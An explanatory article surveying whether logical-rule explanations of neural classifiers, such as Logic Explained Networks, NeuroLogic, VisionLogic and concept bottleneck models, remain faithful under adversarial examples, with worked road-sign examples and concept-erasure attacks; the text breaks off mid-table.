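# Do logical explanations of a classifier stay faithful under adversarial inputs?

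## What a rule says about a classifier, and how an attacked input can break it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their decisions from thousands or millions of numerical weights. Looking at the weights tells a person almost nothing about why the network classified a given photograph as a stop sign. Many researchers therefore try to explain these decisions in a form people can read. One such form is a logical rule, such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, then it is a stop sign". The "if" part of a rule is called its antecedent. It is made up of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "red" and "octagonal".

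Small, well-chosen changes to an input can often make a classifier misbehave, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the typical case with images, in which the model puts the altered picture in a class the attacker chose, while people still see what was there before. In one demonstration it lists, researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. Under L∞, a common measure for images, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε.

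An undefended classifier can fail almost completely within such a budget. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, trained five kinds of network on photographs of German traffic signs and attacked them with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly nudges a picture in the direction that most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change within the budget. One small network had an F1 score (a standard measure of classification quality, where 1 is perfect) of 0.968 on clean pictures and 0.057 on attacked ones. A vision transformer, a larger and more modern design, fell from 0.917 to zero. The budget was 0.3, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the changes may have been visible. A rule that explained such a network before the attack may or may not explain it afterwards.

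### Where a rule gets its concepts

A network that takes in pixels has no input called "octagonal", so a concept detector has to score whether the concept is present. Dankworth and colleagues add their detectors after training. They freeze the network, record the activity of a hidden layer on a set of labelled pictures, and fit a linear model that turns this activity into a score between 0 and 1. A concept bottleneck model has its detectors built in, because the network first predicts the concepts and then computes the class from those predictions. A rule needs "true" or "false", so a cut-off, typically 0.5, converts each score. The rule fires on an input when its whole antecedent is true.

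The two designs leave an attacker different openings. An added detector and the class output are separate read-outs of one network, so an attack can move one and leave the other where it was. In a bottleneck model the class depends on the concept scores, and rule and class can come apart only where the rule simplifies that last step. (Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "octagonal", for instance, yet the last step may treat them differently.)

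### One-way, two-way, local and global rules

Here ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The rule red ∧ octagonal → stop sign gives a sufficient condition. A single input that the detectors score as red and octagonal but the model puts in another class refutes it. A blue triangle that the model calls a stop sign does not, because the rule doesn't cover blue triangles. The reverse rule, stop sign → red ∧ octagonal, gives a necessary condition, that whatever the model calls a stop sign must be red and octagonal. The two-way rule, red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign, where ↔ means "if and only if", makes both claims, so it covers every input and either example would refute it.

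(The vocabulary is a trap here. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, which introduced neural networks that take concepts as inputs and yield formulas of this sort, use "IF rule" for the arrow from class to formula, the reverse of what most readers would guess.)

A one-way rule can also hold simply because its condition is never met. For example, a rule about purple octagons passes every test if the detectors never report a purple octagon. Such rules inflate rule compliance, the share of given rules that a model's concept and class outputs satisfy, which is partly why Dankworth and colleagues don't use it as their main measure.

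Rules also differ in scope. A global rule applies to all inputs, so a counterexample can come from anywhere. A local rule explains one decision. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, a photograph of a face is explained by nose ∧ lips → human, and a photograph of someone from behind by feet ∧ hair ∧ ears → human. Joining the two antecedents with "or" gives a broader rule. Only an input inside the region for which a local rule was offered can refute it, and the rule's makers do not always say where that region ends. Some rules are stated only as a rate, for example that 95% of matching inputs get the class, and a single exception does not refute them. At the other extreme are abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values proved sufficient for the model's prediction.

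Local rules bring a further complication, which is that the explanation method can run again on the attacked picture and return a new rule. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of attacks on explanations, write the standard attack as a change from x to x′ such that

f(x′) ≈ f(x), while g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x),

where f is the model and g the explanation method. The prediction stays and the explanation moves. That is a failure of stability. It need not be a failure of faithfulness, since each explanation might describe the model correctly at its own input.

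### Faithful to the model, true of the sign

The word "faithful" needs a precise definition because researchers measure it in ways that conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that score or select the important parts of an input, and showed that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour", which does not specify which comparisons count or how to add them up.

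Faithfulness can be defined more narrowly for logical rules. A rule is faithful on an input when its verdict agrees with the model's decision, whether or not either is correct. A one-way rule that does not fire has no verdict, so it cannot be unfaithful on that input. The purpose of this agreement is to help predict the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Related inputs include adversarial examples, which an opponent chooses.

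A rule can be true of a classifier without being true of the objects it classifies. Ciravegna and colleagues mention the formula snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf, which may describe a classifier perfectly but is a very poor description of wolves. This mismatch is useful to a developer because it could reveal bias in the training images.

### Four attacked road signs

Suppose a sign classifier is explained by the rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign, and the rule holds on every clean picture. An attacker can then produce four outcomes.

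| | Actual sign | Detected as red and octagonal | Predicted class | One-way rule (red ∧ octagonal → stop sign) | Two-way rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stop sign | Yes | Speed limit | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| 2 | Stop sign | No | Stop sign | No verdict | Unfaithful |
| 3 | Stop sign | No | Speed limit | No verdict | Faithful |
| 4 | Yield sign | Yes | Stop sign | Faithful | Faithful |

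In the first case, the rule fires but the predicted class changes. Anyone relying on the rule would expect "stop sign", which is what the sign is but not what the model outputs. In the second, the model still gives the correct class, but its concept scores no longer indicate an octagon. An attacker who checks only the class would count this picture as a failure and discard it. Dankworth and colleagues deliberately search for such pictures by attacking the necessary condition "not octagonal implies not stop sign". The sufficient condition still holds for these pictures because it applies only when the concept scores indicate an octagon.

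The third and fourth outcomes leave the two-way rule intact. In the third, the model no longer detects the octagon in a real stop sign and no longer classifies it as a stop sign. In the fourth, it detects redness and eight sides in a triangular yield sign and labels it "stop sign". The rule and the model agree in both cases, and both are wrong about the sign. A driver would probably find these the worst of the four outcomes, but they don't make the rule less faithful, so checking the rule against the class won't reveal the error.

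These results assume that the detectors supply the concepts, and they change if a person looking at the picture supplies them instead. The person sees a red octagon in the first three cases and a triangle in the fourth, so the two-way rule now agrees with the model only in the second case, where the model got the class right. Used this way, the rule measures the model's errors, provided that red octagons really are stop signs, and no longer describes how the model's own concepts relate to its classes. When a paper reports that a rule broke under attack, it therefore matters a good deal whether the concepts came from detectors or from a person.

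*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) presents an earlier framework that sorts similar cases by what an attacker can achieve when a person sees the input, the predicted class and the explanation. In the first case, the class is right and the explanation is wrong, which corresponds to outcome 2. In another, the class is wrong but the explanation still fits the true class, as in outcome 1. In a third, both are wrong. Vadillo and colleagues single out the version of this case in which the explanation supports the wrong class, because it gives the person a reason to believe the error. Outcomes 3 and 4 belong to this version. The explanation may also fit neither the true class nor the predicted one, which they consider the hardest to get past an observer. The framework judges explanations by what a person would find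 coherent, so a rule that accurately reports the model and one that merely sounds right can fall into the same case. It therefore does not settle whether an explanation is faithful.

### A model that is its own explanation

Some classifiers consist entirely of rules. A rule list, for example, is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first one that matches decides the class. Its rules are faithful on every input, attacked or not, because they are the model, so outcomes 1 and 2 cannot happen.

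A classifier can be attacked even when a rule explains it exactly. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a rule extracted from a loan classifier, "FICO score ≤ 649 → bad loan" (FICO is a widely used American credit score). That classifier was far more complicated than the rule, but a hypothetical lender could use the rule as its whole model, with "good loan" for everyone else. It would refuse an applicant with 649 points and lend to one with 650. An applicant at 649 who gains a point without becoming any likelier to repay has made an adversarial example with a one-point change. The rule explains both decisions exactly, and the applicant can use it to work out what to change. NIST dates attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters, which are among the easiest classifiers to understand, to 2004.

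### Fidelity, precision and coverage

A rule is either faithful to the model on a single input or not, but researchers usually report shares over many inputs. Fidelity is the share of a given set of inputs on which the rule and the model agree. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule's antecedent that the model assigns to the class the rule predicts. Coverage is the share of all inputs that match the antecedent. Ribeiro and colleagues define precision and coverage over a distribution of altered versions of the input they are explaining, so both numbers depend on how the input is altered.

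Suppose the stop-sign rule fires on 500 of 10,000 pictures, and the model calls 495 of those stop signs. The model also calls 20 other pictures stop signs, although the rule did not fire on them. Coverage is 5% and precision is 99%. The two-way rule disagrees with the model on 5 + 20 = 25 pictures, so its fidelity is 99.75%. Precision doesn't count the 20, which are the same kind of disagreement as outcome 2.

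Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model or rule gets right, and none of these numbers measures it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) fitted decision trees to imitate neural networks, then measured both the trees' accuracy and their fidelity, meaning how often they agreed with the networks. A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one is called a surrogate, and each path through a decision tree is a rule. On heart-disease records, the tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

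A fidelity of 94.1% on 303 patients means the tree and the network disagree on about 18 of them. That may be tolerable for ordinary patients. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one region where the two disagree, so high average fidelity on unmodified data is weak evidence of fidelity on attacked inputs.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Many attackers care only about the class. They want either any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), and whatever happens to the rule is a side effect. Others may want to change the class but keep the explanation, so that a reviewer notices nothing. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) finds that an attack can force a chosen class while keeping the explanation close to the original, though it studies classifiers of signals such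 as heart recordings, whose explanations are not logical rules. An attacker may instead keep the class and corrupt the explanation. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a loan application that is correctly refused but with a wrong explanation, which leaves the applicant fixing the wrong thing. An attacker who expects someone to compare the rule with the class will want to change both together.

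The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute which pixel changes move the class or a concept score fastest. NIST regards this as the worst-case test. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the confidence scores or labels that come back, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the original. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the weights.

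Publishing the rule also adds to what an attacker knows, since explanations can leak useful information, as Vadillo and colleagues warn. If red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign is faithful near a given picture, an attacker can infer from it that suppressing the octagon will change the class. To make the rule itself false, the attacker must instead change either the class or the concept score while holding the other fixed. That takes some access to the concept detectors, or at least a good guess about how they behave.

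## Rules read out of a network: Logic Explained Networks and their adversarial test

How easily an attacker can make a rule disagree with its model depends on how the rule was derived. Ciravegna and colleagues introduced the Logic Explained Network (LEN), which derives its rule from a table of the network's own predictions. The rule is almost perfectly faithful to the network on the rows of that table, but it can disagree with the network on inputs that match no row.

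### From concept scores to a formula

A LEN takes a list of concept scores between 0 and 1 and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The concept scores can come from detectors or straight from the data, such as hospital records in which someone has sorted each measurement into ranges like "low blood pressure" and "high blood pressure".

A formula with a hundred conditions would explain little, so the training favours networks that use few concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training error, equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. In the variant they call the μ network, they also prune concepts halfway through training, so the network can adjust to their removal. For each concept, they compute the combined size of the weights leading out of it, divide by the largest such value,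 and remove the concept if the result is below 0.5.

Next comes the formula itself. They run the available examples through the trained network and convert every concept score and every class score to true or false, with a cut-off of 0.5. Each example becomes a row in a truth table, which lists the concepts' values and the network's decision. A row in which the network chose the class becomes a conjunction. With ¬ for "not", a sign that scores 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.2 for lettered becomes

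red ∧ octagonal ∧ ¬lettered.

Joining these conjunctions with ∨ ("or") gives a formula for the whole class. Many examples produce the same row, so the formula has far fewer conjunctions than there are examples, and Boolean algebra can shorten it further. Ciravegna and colleagues also suggest keeping only the most frequent conjunctions, because rare ones may come from outliers. Dropping the rare ones is sensible for readability, but an attacker will look for exactly those combinations.

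All their supervised experiments use the two-way rule.

### How well the formulas match on ordinary data

The μ network is one of three variants, which differ mainly in what they prune. In the ψ network, each neuron keeps only a few incoming connections (the suggested range is two to nine), so each neuron gets its own small formula, and the final rule combines these formulas. The ReLU network prunes nothing permanently. For any one input, it behaves like a single weighted sum. The method copies that sum, drops the small weights from the copy, and uses the copy only to write the explanation.

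The fidelity figures below are percentages on examples held out from training.

| Task | ψ network | ReLU network | μ network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival of intensive-care patients | 51.6 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 69.7 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 65.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Bird species | 77.3 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

The ψ network's designers rate it as the most interpretable, but its formulas are the least faithful. On the patient records, its formula agrees with the network about half the time, which is what random guessing between the two classes would achieve. This is probably because the method rounds every hidden neuron's output to true or false, and the errors accumulate.

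Ciravegna and colleagues make a stronger claim than this table supports. When they compare LENs with other methods, they write that for a network interpretable by design "the extracted explanations will perfectly match the classifier predictions". That holds for decision trees and rule lists, which score 100% in the same comparison, but a LEN classifies with its weights and its formula is a summary extracted afterwards, so the two can disagree.

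The formulas also change from one training run to the next. A consistency score measures how often the same concepts reappear when the researchers retrain on other portions of the data or from other starting points. For the μ network, the score ranges from 100% on the digits to 41.7% on the democracy data. Evidently, quite different formulas can fit the same data about equally well.

### Classifier or mimic

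A LEN can be the classifier itself, learning from the true labels, so that the formula describes the LEN's own decisions. It can also learn to reproduce the outputs of an existing black-box model, using the same training error but with the black box's predictions in place of the labels. Ciravegna's published doctoral thesis, *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (2025), covers the two uses in separate chapters, one on explaining a classifier with an auxiliary network and one on a network that is explainable by design.

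The distinction matters for an attack because the formula may misdescribe the mimic, and the mimic may disagree with the black box. If each pair agrees on 90% of inputs, the formula and the black box are guaranteed to agree on only 80%. An attacker can target the black box without interacting with the mimic, and there is no particular reason to expect a mimic trained on ordinary examples to reproduce the black box's mistakes on strange ones.

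The original paper tested a mimic only on the patient records. The μ network reproduced the black box's decisions 79.4% of the time, yet its formula supposedly agreed with the black box 88.4% of the time. It would be unwise to rely on the second figure, because it is identical, to two decimal places and with the same margin of error, to the one for the LEN that acted as the classifier.

### Rows that no example reaches

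Three concepts can combine in eight ways. Suppose the training pictures of road signs contain only five of these combinations and the network classifies them all correctly.

| Red | Octagonal | Lettered | In the data? | Network's class | Class from "red ∧ octagonal" | Class from "octagonal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop sign | Stop sign | Stop sign |
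| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Stop sign | Stop sign | Stop sign |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | ? | Other | Other |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Other | Other | Other |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Other | Stop sign |
| No | Yes | No | No | ? | Other | Stop sign |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Other | Other | Other |
| No | No | No | Yes | Other | Other | Other |

The two stop-sign rows in the data give

(red ∧ octagonal ∧ lettered) ∨ (red ∧ octagonal ∧ ¬lettered),

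which algebra shortens to red ∧ octagonal. The long and the short version have the same value in all eight rows, so nothing has gone wrong yet. But even the long version already covers the three combinations that never occurred. It lists only the rows in which the network chose "stop sign", so by default every missing row counts as "other".

Dropping a concept changes those defaults. Every octagonal sign in the data is also red, so "octagonal" alone fits all five known rows, but this shorter formula also assigns "stop sign" to two rows that have no pictures. The three empty rows can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways, and all eight resulting rules, including these two, have 100% fidelity on the training pictures.

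To see what an attacker can do with this, suppose the network's stop-sign score depends on the sum

4 × red + 10 × octagonal − 11,

and the network chooses "stop sign" whenever the sum is positive. Lettering has no effect. A clean stop sign scores 0.95 on both concepts, which gives 3.8 + 9.5 − 11 = 2.3. The weight on "red" is 0.4 times the weight on "octagonal", which is below the pruning cut-off of 0.5, so the explanation becomes octagonal ↔ stop sign. In the ReLU variant the network itself goes on using "red".

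An attacker now tints a stop sign slightly, and the score for red drops to 0.45. This moves the sign into the fifth row of the table, "not red, octagonal, lettered". The sum is 1.8 + 9.5 − 11 = 0.3, so the network still classifies it as "stop sign". The formula "octagonal" matches this output, but "red ∧ octagonal" does not. A little more tint lowers the score for red to 0.30 and the sum to −0.3. The network switches to "other", which makes "red ∧ octagonal" faithful and "octagonal" unfaithful. Because both tinted signs are in the same row, no formula over these three true-or-false concepts can match the network on both.

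The μ variant would have avoided part of this problem because it removes "red" from the network as well as from the formula, so altering redness alone could no longer change the predicted class. The rounding problem would remain for "octagonal".

Real LENs leave far more rows empty. In the digit task, the concepts are the ten digits and the classes are "odd" and "even". Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and if the detectors work perfectly, only ten of these occur, since a picture shows one digit. Ciravegna and colleagues print two of the formulas they extracted for "even". The one from the μ network is

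¬One ∧ ¬Three ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Seven ∧ ¬Nine,

which is true in 32 of the 1,024 rows. The one from the ReLU network requires exactly one even digit to be present and all the others to be absent, which is true in five. On clean digits, formulas of both kinds agree with their networks more than 99.8% of the time. Yet they contradict each other in 27 rows. An attacker who smudges a digit until all ten detectors fall below 0.5 lands in one of them, where the μ network's formula gives "even" and the ReLU network's formula does not. The two formulas describe different networks, so each might still be right about its own, but near-perfect fidelity on clean digits tells us nothing about that.

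For birds, almost all of the table's rows are empty. The researchers use 108 visual attributes, which allow about 3 × 10³² combinations. To reduce noise, they gave every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, so the labels for the 200 species fill at most 200 rows. In practice, the detectors' mistakes will add a few more. Short formulas do well because they have so few rows to separate. According to one formula from a ReLU network, a bird is a black-footed albatross if and only if it is medium-sized, its bill is neither black nor of the "all-purpose" shape, and its wings are not multicoloured. This may be an adequate description of the network on the 200 species, but it omits 104 attributes that the network still has access to.

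Ciravegna and colleagues can enforce the match between formula and class only on the combinations of concepts in their sample. They acknowledge that they assume, as earlier work did, that the match holds in the rest of the concept space. This assumption is reasonable for new photographs from the same collection, and the held-out scores support it. It is less safe for adversarial examples, because an attacker can search for combinations where it fails.

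### The adversarial test of 2021

The original paper's experiment with attacked images tested whether LEN formulas can help spot attacks, not whether the formulas stay faithful.

The experiment used the bird photographs, 11,788 pictures of 200 species. The researchers trained a new classifier, a standard image network called ResNet-18, to predict both the species and the visual attributes. They then inserted the formulas that LENs had produced in the earlier bird experiments into a rejection method by Melacci and colleagues, which uses logical rules to decide whether an input looks adversarial. If the network predicts a black-footed albatross but the attributes it predicts don't fit the formula for that species, something is probably wrong with the picture.

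The attack was APGD-CE, a refinement of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It was white-box and targeted the classifier's 200 species outputs. Nothing in the description suggests that the attacker also tried to adjust the attributes or satisfy the rules.

The perturbation budget was ε = 0.5, but the description of the experiment doesn't name the distance measure, which determines how large a change this allows. If each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle. If 0.5 is instead the total Euclidean distance over a 224 by 224 colour image, an evenly spread change comes to about 0.0013 per value, roughly a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

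Ciravegna and colleagues report that the attacked classifier's accuracy rose significantly with the rules from all three variants, but they show the results only in a bar chart, with no numbers in the text. Their measure, "robust accuracy", comes from Melacci and colleagues. It presumably counts rejecting an attacked picture as a success, since otherwise a rejection method could hardly raise it. The ReLU network's formulas defended better than the μ network's but took more computation.

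If anything, this result is evidence against faithfulness. The defence rejects a picture when the rules and the network's outputs disagree, so it works only to the extent that attacks cause such disagreement. Of the four attacked road signs, it could catch outcomes 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4.

The attack targeted a ResNet-18, but the formulas came from LENs on top of a different image network. The ResNet-18's outputs only had to satisfy the formulas, which served as general knowledge about birds. A violation therefore reveals an inconsistency in those outputs. The LENs that the formulas explain were never attacked.

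The comparison between the variants supports treating faithfulness and defence as separate questions. The ReLU network's formulas made the better defence but were less faithful, matching their own network on 89.3% of clean bird photographs, against 95.2% for the μ network's. They were also about four times as long, averaging 61 terms against 15. With more conditions, an attacked picture is more likely to violate at least one, but so is a clean picture. The paper doesn't separately count the clean pictures that were wrongly rejected.

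The researchers present the experiment, which dates from 2021, as a brief exploration. LENs have since served as a baseline for newer systems, including AGAIN, which tries to correct explanations disturbed by an attack. Ciravegna's thesis also separates the topics, covering the detection of attacks in the part on using known rules and the extraction of explanations in the part on learning new ones.

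### NeuroLogic: conditions taken from hidden neurons

A LEN needs concepts that people have named in advance, and collecting such labels is expensive. Some newer methods instead use the activity of hidden neurons in an already trained network as the conditions in a rule.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, look for neurons that respond more strongly to one class than to the others. For each neuron and class they search for the best threshold t, using a score they call purity:

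purity(t) = (share of the class's inputs with activation of at least t) + (share of all other inputs with activation below t).

A neuron that carries no information about the class has a purity of about 1, and one that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2. The neurons with the highest purity for a class become its predicates. A predicate is true when its neuron's activation reaches the threshold.

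From here the method resembles a LEN. Each example of the class gives a pattern of true and false predicates, each distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, and a disjunction joins the conjunctions. In the paper's illustration, five inputs and four predicates produce three distinct patterns out of sixteen possible. A decision tree then condenses the formula. The tree has to assign every pattern to a class, including those that no input produced, so it fills in the missing rows of the truth table, as pruning does.

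On four small benchmarks, the NeuroLogic rules agreed with the networks on 90.3% to 92.7% of inputs. An older method, CGXplain, did slightly better on three of the four, although its rules were usually much longer. A high fidelity figure can mean little when one class is rare, as in the benchmark for distinguishing two types of breast tumour, where the rarer type accounts for only 8.7% of cases. Always guessing the common type would be right about 91.3% of the time, while the NeuroLogic rules, the most accurate of the four methods compared, were right 90.7% of the time. Their fidelity of 92.0% may therefore largely reflect that both the rules and the network usually choose the common type, whereas an attacker would be interested in the other patients.

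Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to a much larger network, DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters that another developer had trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The network classified 80.59% of the test tweets correctly, and the rules from its last layer classified 80.58% correctly. Despite this similar accuracy, the network and the rules would disagree on almost 39% of the test tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. Geng and colleagues call the rules faithful to the model's decision boundaries but report no fidelity figure for this experiment.

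A predicate such as "neuron 412 is above 0.7" explains little until it is tied to something readable. For the tweets, the researchers hide a word and check whether part of the rule switches off. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness responds to words such as "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". In the first two layers, it responds mostly to words such as "the" and "of". As a sadness detector, the word-based version has an F1 score of 0.499, which is low but better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary. Most of the explanation's accuracy thus belongs to the version over neurons, which people can't read. Anyone who relies on the readable version faces a second gap, between the words and the neuron rule. An attacker could exploit it by writing a sad tweet without any of the listed words.

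The main experiments include no adversarial test, but the layer the predicates come from should affect how much room an attacker has. Predicates from the last hidden layer leave about as little room as a concept bottleneck model does. If they come from an earlier layer, each layer between that one and the last hidden layer gives the attacker more room.

### VisionLogic: what happens to predicates when the image changes

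Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, apply a related idea to four large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They use the last layer, where the score for a class k is a plain sum,

F_k = b_k + Σ_j W_kj z_j,

in which z_j is the activity of neuron j, W_kj is its weight for that class and b_k is a constant. To explain a decision, they sort the neurons by how much each adds to the score of the predicted class. They then add the neurons one at a time until the partial sums produce the same prediction as the full network. Very few are needed. The median is one neuron for ResNet-50 and between three and seven for the other three networks.

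This selection is faithful in a strict sense, because keeping those neurons and setting all the others to zero always gives the same class. For the same reason, it can't reveal an attack. If an attacker makes the network classify a picture of a cat as a toaster, the procedure will find the few neurons that are enough to produce "toaster".

To compare pictures, the method turns each selected neuron into a predicate, which is true when the neuron's activation passes a threshold. The threshold is the neuron's lowest activation among the class's training pictures in which the procedure selected it (or the highest, if its activation is negative). These thresholds hold up well on new photographs, where 97.4% to 98.9% of the selected neurons that had a predicate for the class passed. But a threshold set by the weakest example is easy to pass, and many predicates are true in far more pictures than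 those in which the procedure selects their neurons. For one class in a vision transformer, a predicate was true in 78.1% of pictures, while the procedure selected its neuron in only 10.0%. The thresholds also differ between classes, and the method always uses those of the predicted class, so an attack that changes the predicted class also changes what the predicates mean.

Geng and colleagues find out what a VisionLogic predicate responds to by blurring the region of the picture that seems to drive its neuron and checking whether the predicate switches off. If it doesn't, they enlarge the region and try again. On 100 pictures per network, the search succeeded for 274 of 276 predicates in the vision transformer and for 116 of 129 in ResNet-50.

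So the predicates are easy to switch off, but this is weaker evidence about their meaning than it may seem. In ResNet-50, the median successful blur covered 46.3% of the picture. Randomly placed rectangles of about the same area still switched off 81.4% of the predicates, with a median area of 60.7%. Blurring half a photograph disturbs many things at once, and the paper acknowledges that some of the effect may come from the blur itself.

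The test also counts a region as soon as the neuron crosses its threshold, whether or not the network's prediction changes. Some of these pictures may well be examples of outcome 2, in which the condition disappears but the class stays the same. Counting them would have shown how closely predicates and decisions are linked, at least under blurring.

The names people give to predicates add another weakness. In the highlighted regions, the researchers found that one ResNet-50 neuron responds to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. If someone labels this neuron "fox ears", a rule that uses the label could match the network perfectly and still be false of the picture. An attacker could look for other triangles that activate the neuron.

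VisionLogic's explanations helped people predict the networks' answers on ordinary pictures. In a study with 465 participants, those who saw its explanations for huskies and wolves correctly guessed the network's answers to new pictures 91.0% of the time by the last session, compared with 70.3% for those who saw no explanations. In a separate task with kit foxes and red foxes, meant to help people understand cases in which the network fails, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation. This result is discouraging because failures are the closest the study comes to adversarial inputs.

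The first version of the paper, from March 2025, came closer to testing faithfulness under attack. It combined the predicates into rules for whole classes, which agreed with the networks on 62% to 72% of unaltered images. It also examined the predicates after successful attacks with projected gradient descent, noise and pixelation, but it did not measure how often the rules still agreed with the networks on the attacked images.

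## Attacks on the concept detectors beneath the rules

A rule such as red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign describes how a model gets from concepts to a class, but not how it gets from the picture to the concepts. An attacker who can alter the picture can interfere with that earlier step.

A concept bottleneck model computes concept scores g(x) for a picture x, and a function f then turns those scores into a class, f(g(x)). The rule's output also depends on the picture only through g(x). So if the rule agrees with f on every possible set of scores, it agrees with the model on every picture, including attacked ones. This is why the explanation for the attacked yield sign was perfectly faithful even though it mentioned an octagon that isn't in the picture. The same should hold for related designs, such as the neural probabilistic circuits in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural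 Probabilistic Circuits* (2025).

Detectors can report absent concepts even without an attacker. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an experiment in which models still reported a concept after researchers masked the part of the picture that contained it. In another experiment, the pixels that most influenced a concept score included irrelevant background. Training rewards a detector for matching the labels, whichever part of the picture it uses. So an attacker who wants to remove "octagonal" from the detector's output may not have to change the outline of the sign.

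### Erasure, introduction and confounding

An attacker can also change the concepts a model detects without changing the class it predicts. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, defined three attacks of this kind. In their example, the model gives an altered knee X-ray the same grade for arthritis severity but a high score for bone spurs, which could lead a doctor to treat spurs that aren't there.

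In all three attacks, the attacker searches for a small change δ to the picture that maximises an objective that counts flipped concepts. No pixel may change by more than the budget ε, and the predicted class must stay the same. Let g_j(x) be the score of concept j and γ the cut-off above which the concept counts as present. I[z] is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Erasure removes concepts. If P is the set of present concepts that the attacker wants gone, the objective is

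Σ_{j in P} ( I[γ − g_j(x + δ)] − I[γ − g_j(x)] ).

The second term is zero for every concept in P because they all start above the cut-off. The sum is therefore the number of targeted concepts that the attack pushes below the cut-off.

Introduction does the reverse. If N is a set of absent concepts, the objective is

Σ_{j in N} ( I[g_j(x + δ) − γ] − I[g_j(x) − γ] ),

which counts the targeted concepts that rise above the cut-off. Confounding adds the two sums together, so it rewards the attacker for removing present concepts and adding absent ones at once. (The published formula has P under both sums, but the accompanying text makes clear that the second should be N.)

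Take a stop sign with scores of 0.90 for red, 0.55 for octagonal, 0.80 for lettered and 0.45 for triangular, and a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose the model chooses "stop sign" whenever

4 × red + 4 × octagonal + 2 × lettered − 3 × triangular − 4

is positive. The attacker targets "octagonal" for removal and "triangular" for introduction.

| | Octagonal | Triangular | Objective | Stop-sign sum | Concepts reported |
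| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean picture | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | 2.05 | Red, octagonal, lettered |
| Erasure | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.77 | Red, lettered |
| Introduction | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.81 | Red, octagonal, lettered, triangular |
| Confounding | 0.48 | 0.53 | 2 | 1.53 | Red, lettered, triangular |

After the confounding attack, the model detects a red, lettered triangle but still classifies it as a stop sign, and the class never comes close to changing. These attacks work in a bottleneck model because the last step uses the exact concept scores, whereas the explanation uses only "true" and "false". If the last step also used rounded values, the attacker could flip only concepts that made no difference to the class.

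The counts are awkward to optimise directly. A score that drops from 0.90 to 0.51 leaves the count unchanged, so the attacker gets no hint that the attack is making progress. Sinha and colleagues therefore work with the raw scores. For erasure, the attacker in effect maximises

α × (score of the current class) − β × (sum of the targeted concept scores),

where the weights α and β set how much each goal matters. For introduction, the minus becomes a plus. (The signs in the paper's formulas and pseudocode don't always agree, and this version follows the stated goals.) At each step, the attack moves every pixel by 0.0001 in the helpful direction, and it stops if the class changes or the budget runs out.

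### How often the attacks worked

Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on handwritten digits with 12 concepts, birds with 112 and knee X-rays with 10. They drew 500 test pictures from each collection and skipped those that the model misclassified or whose concepts it mostly got wrong. For erasure, they attacked each present concept separately, and the table gives the percentage they removed. In the X-rays, where concepts are graded instead of marked present or absent, a concept counted as removed if its value moved by more than 2.

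| Attack and training method | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
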